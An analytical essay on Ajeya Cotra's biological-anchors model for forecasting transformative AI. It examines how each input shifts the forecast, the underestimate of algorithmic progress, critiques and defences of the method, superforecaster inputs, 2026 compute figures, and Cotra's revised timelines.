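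Other readers questioned whether passing as a human writer is the right target. They argued that an important scientific paper differs from the papers before it, so a model could imitate the literature perfectly and contribute nothing new. Barnett replied that he wanted to measure how hard it is to reason reliably over long stretches, and that existing language models already wrote original poems. Another commenter objected that science involves observation, and that learning from experiments might follow a different scaling law. Barnett agreed that he had no data on this. He thought the Direct Approach would most likely be useless for forecasting TAI, but that existing forecasting models were probably worse.

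The length of the finished text may also be a poor guide to the difficulty of the work. An equation that describes a physical law takes one line, but finding it can require keeping many facts in mind. Cotra had a similar problem with horizon length. Both methods depend on the span over which a model has to perform well, and estimating that span is largely a matter of judgement.

Recent models suggest that imitation is a much stricter standard than competence, at least in software. According to the formula, training a model to pass as human over the 500,000 tokens of a working week would take 10⁴⁰ FLOP with the corrected fit and 10⁴⁴ with the original. No developer has used nearly that much compute, yet models already complete some week-long programming tasks.

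## Which inputs move the forecast, and which proved wrong

Cotra's formula for training compute is a product, so its logarithm is a sum:

log C = log F + log H + log K + α × log P

With her central values and a one-second horizon, the four terms are 16, 0, 3.2 and 11.6. They add up to 30.8, which gives the worked example's 6.5 × 10³⁰ FLOP. Each input's effect on the total can then be measured in orders of magnitude (OOM).

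Raising the estimate of required training compute tenfold delays the forecast by the time developers need to increase their effective compute tenfold. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency gain from better algorithms. If it grows 3.6-fold a year, as Cotra expected according to Astral Codex Ten, a tenfold increase takes ln 10 / ln 3.6, or 1.8 years. At the 10.7-fold annual growth measured since then, it takes about one year.

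| Change in an input | Shift in training compute (OOM) | Years at 3.6-fold growth | Years at 10.7-fold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| H from one second to 32 years | 9 | 16 | 9 |
| F and P together, across Carlsmith's range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s for the brain | 7.2 | 13 | 7 |
| H up by one band | 3 | 5.4 | 2.9 |
| F and P together, up tenfold | 1.8 | 3.2 | 1.7 |
| α up by 0.1, with K fixed at 1,700 | 1.4 | 2.6 | 1.4 |
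| P alone, up tenfold | 0.8 | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| K from 300 to 1,700 | 0.8 | 1.4 | 0.7 |
| α up by 0.1, with the rule pinned to GPT-3 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

The horizon has the widest range, but F, the estimate of the brain's computation, also sets the parameter count, P, so the gap between their effects on the forecast is smaller than their ranges suggest. With DeepMind's corrected exponent of 1, a tenfold increase in F would raise the total a hundredfold, so the correction made the forecast more sensitive to F.

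### Two ways to change the exponent

The table has two rows for α because the effect of changing it depends on whether K changes too. If K stays at 1,700, the rule gives a one-parameter model the same amount of data whatever α is, and the effect of changing α builds up over the 14.5 OOM between that model and Cotra's. Raising α by 0.1 then multiplies the data by 28. If one instead adjusts K so that the rule always gives GPT-3's 3 × 10¹¹ tokens at GPT-3's size, the effect builds up over only 3.2 OOM, and the same increase roughly doubles the data.

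The second method is more sensible, since any believable rule has to give reasonable answers for models that people have already trained. It also narrows the spread. In the comments under *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis*, Daniel Kokotajlo calculated a spread of about 15 orders of magnitude (OOM) for exponents from 0.3 to 1.6. Fixing K gives an even larger spread of 19 OOM, but it also implies that GPT-3 needed 4 million tokens at one extreme and 1.7 × 10²¹ at the other. Pinning the rule to GPT-3 leaves a spread of 4.2 OOM, from about 3 × 10¹² to 4.5 × 10¹⁶ data points.

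The rule's starting point, GPT-3, is uncertain by about one order of magnitude, because DeepMind's ratio implies that OpenAI should have trained it on 12 times as many tokens. Even so, the exponent is a much smaller source of uncertainty than Kokotajlo's calculation suggests.

The next table applies four versions of the data rule to a model with 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters.

| Rule | Data points | Shift from Cotra's rule (OOM) |
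|---|---|---|
| GPT-3's tokens scaled up with an exponent of 0.37 | 5 × 10¹² | −2.1 |
| 5,000 × P^0.74 | 2.6 × 10¹⁴ | −0.4 |
| 1,700 × P^0.8 | 6.5 × 10¹⁴ | 0 |
| 20 data points per parameter | 6 × 10¹⁵ | +1.0 |

The lowest and highest rules differ by about three orders of magnitude, the same as moving H by one band. Cotra's rule and DeepMind's differ by one order of magnitude, which is equivalent to between one and two years of growth at the rates above.

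### Why later orders of magnitude take longer

A constant growth rate simplifies Cotra's model, in which spending growth slows over time. Hadshar describes Cotra's spending assumptions in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*. The cost of the largest training run doubles every six months until it reaches $1 billion in 2025. It then doubles every two years at first, with growth gradually slowing. Once spending reaches its limit of 1% of the largest economy's GDP, it can grow only as fast as that economy, at about 3% a year.

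The table combines this with a hardware price that halves every 2.5 years and a compute requirement that halves every two years, which is Cotra's figure for the medium band. The table treats each change as sudden.

| Stage | Growth in effective compute per year | Years per OOM |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 to 2025 | 7.5-fold | 1.1 |
| From 2025 until spending reaches its limit in the early 2040s | 2.6-fold | 2.4 |
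| Spending at its limit, algorithms still improving | 1.9-fold | 3.5 |
| Spending and algorithmic savings both at their limits | 1.4-fold | 7.5 |

An extra order of magnitude of required training compute adds more than six times as many years at the end of the forecast period as at the beginning. Overestimating the effective horizon length tenfold would therefore hardly matter if models were about to become transformative, but it could delay a forecast date in the second half of the century by most of a decade.

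### The error in algorithmic progress

In February 2026 Scott Alexander reviewed the forecast on Astral Codex Ten. He drew on John Crox's 2025 report card for Tom Davidson's 2023 model, which extended Cotra's approach to allow for AI speeding up its own development. Crox compared the model's growth rates with Epoch AI's data for 2020 to 2025 and projections for the next few years.

Alexander concluded that Cotra and Davidson had come close on spending and hardware prices, which impressed him because it meant they had more or less predicted the boom in data centres. But they had put algorithmic progress at about 30% a year, while Epoch's figure was 200%. By Epoch's figure, the compute needed for a given result fell threefold each year instead of 1.3-fold. On a log scale, this difference accounts for about three-quarters of the gap between 3.6-fold and 10.7-fold growth.

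Most of the rest comes from the length of training runs, which Cotra and Davidson left out. A developer can use more compute by running the same chips for longer. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer runs, and thinks compute may grow more slowly after 2027 if runs stop getting longer.

In a rough calculation, correcting the growth rate of effective compute moves the forecast about ten years earlier. GPT-3 took about 10²³ FLOP, and the medium band's median is 3 × 10³⁴, so effective compute has to grow by 11.5 orders of magnitude. Starting in 2020, that takes until about 2041 at 3.6-fold growth a year and until 2031 at 10.7-fold. Correcting algorithmic progress alone gives about 2032. Cotra's actual median was 2052, so the ten-year shift explains only about half of the gap between her date and one around 2030. Much of the rest comes from the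 slowdown built into her model.

Cotra warned that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other major component. Her main source was a 2020 paper by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*. They retrained image classifiers dating from 2012 to 2019 and measured how much compute each needed to match AlexNet, the best system of 2012. The 2019 model needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet, so the requirement halved about every 16 months. Software for solving a standard set of optimisation problems had improved slightly faster over 21 years.

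She then assumed slower progress for a transformative model, with halving times of two to three and a half years. She reasoned that researchers could work directly on reducing the compute needed for a narrow benchmark, but could not yet do so for a transformative task. A transformative task might also require progress on separate problems, such as vision, language and movement.

That adjustment accounts for only about a third of the error. Halving every 16 months is equivalent to progress of 68% a year, so if Cotra had used the image results unchanged, she would still have been far below 200%. Alexander blames the choice of task. By 2019, matching AlexNet was easy, and researchers had already found most of the simple ways to save compute. At the frontier there was more left to find. (Some new methods also save more compute in large runs than in small ones. Part of the measured progress may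 therefore depend on developers continuing to build larger models.)

### A limit that mattered as much as the rate

Alexander writes that correcting algorithmic progress alone would have brought the forecast very close to current expectations. In Cotra's model, however, this requires changing both the rate of progress and the maximum total saving, which she set at 2 orders of magnitude for the short band, 3 for the medium and 4 for the long.

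At her rate for the medium band, 3 OOM of savings take 20 years and run out in 2040. At a threefold improvement each year, they run out in 2026. After that, the requirement is 3 × 10³¹ FLOP in both cases, and developers have to wait for bigger budgets and cheaper chips. Cotra expected $1 billion to buy 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025. If the limits apply suddenly, the medium band's median becomes affordable in about 2044 at either rate. Without a limit on the savings, the faster rate brings the date forward to 2032. (In the full model, spending growth tapers off gradually, so the dates are later.)

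Threefold progress each year for five years reduces the compute needed 243-fold, which already exceeds Cotra's limit for the short band. Her limits applied to a transformative task rather than language modelling, so this doesn't strictly prove them wrong. But she would have had to drop them and assume a faster rate of progress to forecast a date near 2030.

Crox's results also suggest that the error came from more than one parameter. He made two changes to Davidson's model, which had predicted full automation of the economy in about 2040. Replacing the growth rates with Epoch's, on cautious assumptions, brought the date forward to late 2034. For the second change, Crox assumed that the models of late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks, and inferred that full automation would require 2 × 10³² effective FLOP instead of 10³⁶. This change alone gave 2032. Both together gave late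 2028, and the average across his scenarios was 2030.

Lowering the compute requirement by almost four orders of magnitude moved the date more than correcting the growth rates did. Crox admitted that the 2.5% figure was hard to support with data. Still, Alexander's account of the recalculation mentions only Epoch's numbers, which makes the original requirement look more accurate than Crox's work suggests.

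Alexander thinks a formal sensitivity analysis might have exposed the problem. Cotra let readers change her inputs, but the model still gave less than a 10% chance of a date as early as today's median forecast. He credits Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, with noticing that the model used single fixed values for the rates of hardware and algorithmic progress. It therefore understated the uncertainty about them. In a critique mainly about hardware prices, nostalgebraist had also mentioned in passing that the estimate of algorithmic progress relied on one paper about image classifiers.

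### The year attached to the brain estimate

David Schneider-Joseph pointed out in *Open Thread 422* that most of Cotra's comparisons with the brain had little to do with the algorithms of 2020. This also makes it unclear when to start counting algorithmic progress. Cotra treats her figure as the compute required with 2020 methods and reduces it for every year after that. Someone who made the same comparisons in 2000 would have started reducing the same figure 20 years earlier. In any given year, the two forecasts would differ by 3 OOM with a two-year halving time, or by 9.5 OOM at the measured rate of threefold a year, which is more than the whole range of horizons. Alexander asked whether everyone who had discussed the report had missed this point.

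### Whether the horizons cancel out

Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten that the choice of horizon matters surprisingly little. The highest and lowest anchors cancel out, so the one he considers most plausible, a brain-sized model with a horizon of hours to days, is near the average. Using only that anchor barely changes the estimate.

If one ignores the overlap between the distributions, the median of Cotra's whole forecast is the median of the medium horizon band. The lifetime, short horizon and genome anchors have a combined weight of 35%, and adding half of the medium band's 30% brings the total to 50%. This result depends on weights that Cotra chose by judgement. With 35% on the short band and 15% on the medium one, the overall median would fall to around that of the genome anchor, which is one order of magnitude lower.

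Errors in the estimated chance of an early date don't balance out in the same way. That chance depends mostly on the lifetime anchor and the short band, and nothing at the long end can compensate for an error in either. Open Philanthropy cared most about the chance of an early date, so the short band's weight mattered a great deal for its purposes.

Alexander also argues that the differences between horizons look small beside the 12 orders of magnitude that AI has to cross, and beside an error in a growth rate that compounds every year. In years, though, the effects are similar in size. At 3.6-fold annual growth, moving up two horizon bands adds about 11 years, while tripling the growth rate saves about 10 years over all 12 orders of magnitude. His argument is stronger at the measured growth rate, where each band adds only about three years.

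He also says that METR's results have ruled out the "seconds" anchor. But METR's time horizon is a different quantity from H, and a model could learn to do a week's work from data points that last a few seconds on average.

### Replies to the defence

In a reply on LessWrong, one writer rejected Alexander's view that the forecast was a near success, with sound premises and one badly wrong number. The writer argued that averaging several guesses helps only if the method behind them is sound. Nematodes account for over 90% of the computation in the evolution anchor, although the processing inside individual worms has no bearing on how people evolved. An economist whose forecasts ranged from the return of Christ to the arrival of helpful aliens could also say that the extremes cancelled out, but nobody would trust the forecasts in between.

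The same writer explained when multiplying guesses works well. If five inputs are each wrong by a factor of about two, and the errors are independent, they partly offset each other and the product is wrong by a factor of about five. Cotra's inputs are much less certain. The horizon alone spans a factor of a billion, so errors in the other inputs may not offset an error in it.

People also disagreed about how AI had improved. The writer estimated that OpenAI had trained GPT-5 with at most ten times GPT-4's compute, whereas each earlier generation had used about a hundred times more than the last. Much of the recent progress had come from letting models compute for longer before answering, the kind of change Yudkowsky had said would upset the forecast. A commenter defended Cotra, arguing that long answers soon cost more than hiring a person, so they cannot replace growth in training compute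 for long.

Kokotajlo recalled that when Cotra's spreadsheet came out, he replaced each value with one he found more plausible and got a median of about 2030. A critic said the same method could produce either 2030 or 2050, and asked why he didn't admit that his intuition had come first. Kokotajlo answered that working with the model had changed his intuitions, though he agreed that people tend to fit models to what they already believe.

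His early result supports the framework, because he reached a date close to current expectations by changing only the inputs. It is also evidence against treating 2052 as a finding of the framework, because lowering H by one band and tripling the growth rate changes the date by more than a decade, and the evidence in 2020 did not rule out either change.

### The tournament forecasters

Another group's forecasts moved the date in the opposite direction. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, ran a tournament on existential risks from June to October 2022. The 169 participants included 80 superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting world events. Hadshar worked with the institute to put their median answers into Cotra's model without changing its 2020 training compute requirement.

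| Input or result | Cotra | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| FLOP per dollar | 3.8 × 10¹⁸ in 2025 (revised in 2022) | 7 × 10¹⁷ in 2024 |
| Hardware price halves every | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
| Cost of the largest training run | $1 billion in 2025 | $35 million in 2024 |
| Spending on that run doubles every | 2.5 years | 8.4 years |
| Compute requirement halves every | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years |
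| Probability that the compute is affordable by 2050 | 46% | 20% |
| Median year | 2050 | About 2090 |

(Hadshar lists 2.5 years for the doubling of spending, although Cotra's own text gives about two.)

The superforecasters were more accurate than Cotra on algorithmic progress, the input Alexander blames for her error, yet their median forecast was 40 years later than hers. Spending growth made the largest difference. The most aggressive plausible answers moved the median to about 2065, and the most conservative moved it past 2100.

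The tournament's forecasts are not fully comparable with Cotra's. Participants forecast the retail price of chips, while Cotra allowed for the discounts that large companies get. The tournament's question on algorithms was about image classification, as was Hernandez and Brown's study. Some participants also took chip prices from an outdated Wikipedia article, so they predicted future prices higher than what buyers were already paying.

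The superforecasters drew some of their arguments for low spending from DeepMind's scaling results. According to team notes that Hadshar quotes, one team reasoned that there was too little text to properly train models with more than about 100 billion parameters, so developers would build smaller models and use less compute. This argument was a poor guide to spending. Jacob Hilton had used the same results to argue that a transformative model would need more compute than Cotra thought. The two arguments are compatible, because the team was predicting what developers would choose to train, while Hilton was estimating how much compute a model of a fixed size would require.

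Cotra's 2020 projection for the largest training run in 2025 was 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. xAI's Grok 4, released that year, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, according to Epoch AI. The superforecasters' answers for cost and price imply a largest run of about 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2024.

In a survey after the tournament, the superforecasters gave a 3.75% probability of TAI by 2070, which the survey defined as a year in which the world economy grows by more than 15%. Cotra's model with their inputs gives about 35% by the same year. They evidently doubted that compute alone would be sufficient to produce TAI, or rejected her estimate of how much compute it would take.

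### The training runs of 2026

The short band has the lowest of the three horizon medians, at 10³¹ FLOP. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a *New York Times* figure of nearly 10²⁷ calculations for training OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. That is about fifty million times as many as GPT-1 took in 2018, but still about one ten-thousandth of the short band's median.

Some of the strongest models used even less training compute. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) reports that Anthropic has said most of the Claude models it released in 2026 used no more than 10²⁶ FLOP, including the later stages of training, and that many used considerably less. Another user replied that the word "most" leaves room for Anthropic's largest models to have used more.

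No planned data centre could close the gap through hardware alone. *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025) estimates that Microsoft's Wisconsin site should be able to complete over 225 training runs of GPT-4's size each month by the end of 2027. At about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP per run, the whole site would perform roughly 4.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP a month, and would take about 185 years to reach 10³¹ FLOP.

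But Cotra's median assumes the methods of 2020. Six years of threefold annual progress make 10²⁷ FLOP in 2026 equivalent to about 7 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 2020, a 729-fold gain. This puts the largest runs only about 14 times below the short band's median. If the compute requirement halved every three years, as Cotra assumed for that band, they would be 2,500 times below it.

If effective compute keeps growing 10.7-fold a year, the largest runs will pass 10³¹ in a little over a year. The short band's true median may be nearer 3 × 10³¹, because Cotra expected its requirement to fall by 2 OOM to about 3 × 10²⁹. In that case, the largest runs would pass the median a few months later, in 2028. If nothing transformative has happened by then, that will be only modest evidence against the short band, because its distribution extends several OOM above the median. The medium band's median is about 3 OOM higher.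 Reaching it by about 2031 would require the same growth to continue for several more years, with spending rising from a much higher level.

### Cotra's later dates

In 2022, Cotra moved her own median for TAI from 2050 to 2040 and gave it a 15% probability by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. Readers questioned why the probability rises by nearly four percentage points a year in the late 2030s but by only one a year in the 2040s. Cotra replied that the boom in spending could not last. If developers were already spending tens of billions of dollars on a single model by the 2040s without having reached TAI, they would struggle to raise budgets much further, so the probability would grow more slowly.

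In January 2026, Cotra gave a 10% chance that AI companies would almost fully automate their research that year. She defined this as the point when the leading company could fire all its technical staff and its progress would slow by less than a quarter. By March, she thought her January forecasts for software engineering had been much too conservative.

In a later post on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, she described three stages in the automation of AI research. At "adequacy", AI systems could make at least some progress if all human researchers disappeared. At "parity", losing the AI systems would slow research more than losing the people. At "supremacy", research would go faster without people. She expected adequacy within a couple of years, parity a couple of years after that, and supremacy within another year, in the early 2030s.

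These dates are not directly comparable with 2052, the median estimate of when it would become affordable to train one model that could transform the economy. Research needs no factories or robots, and Cotra expects AI systems to take over the physical production of chips and power plants later. She also warns that once such events seem only a few years away, changing the definition can double or triple the expected wait.
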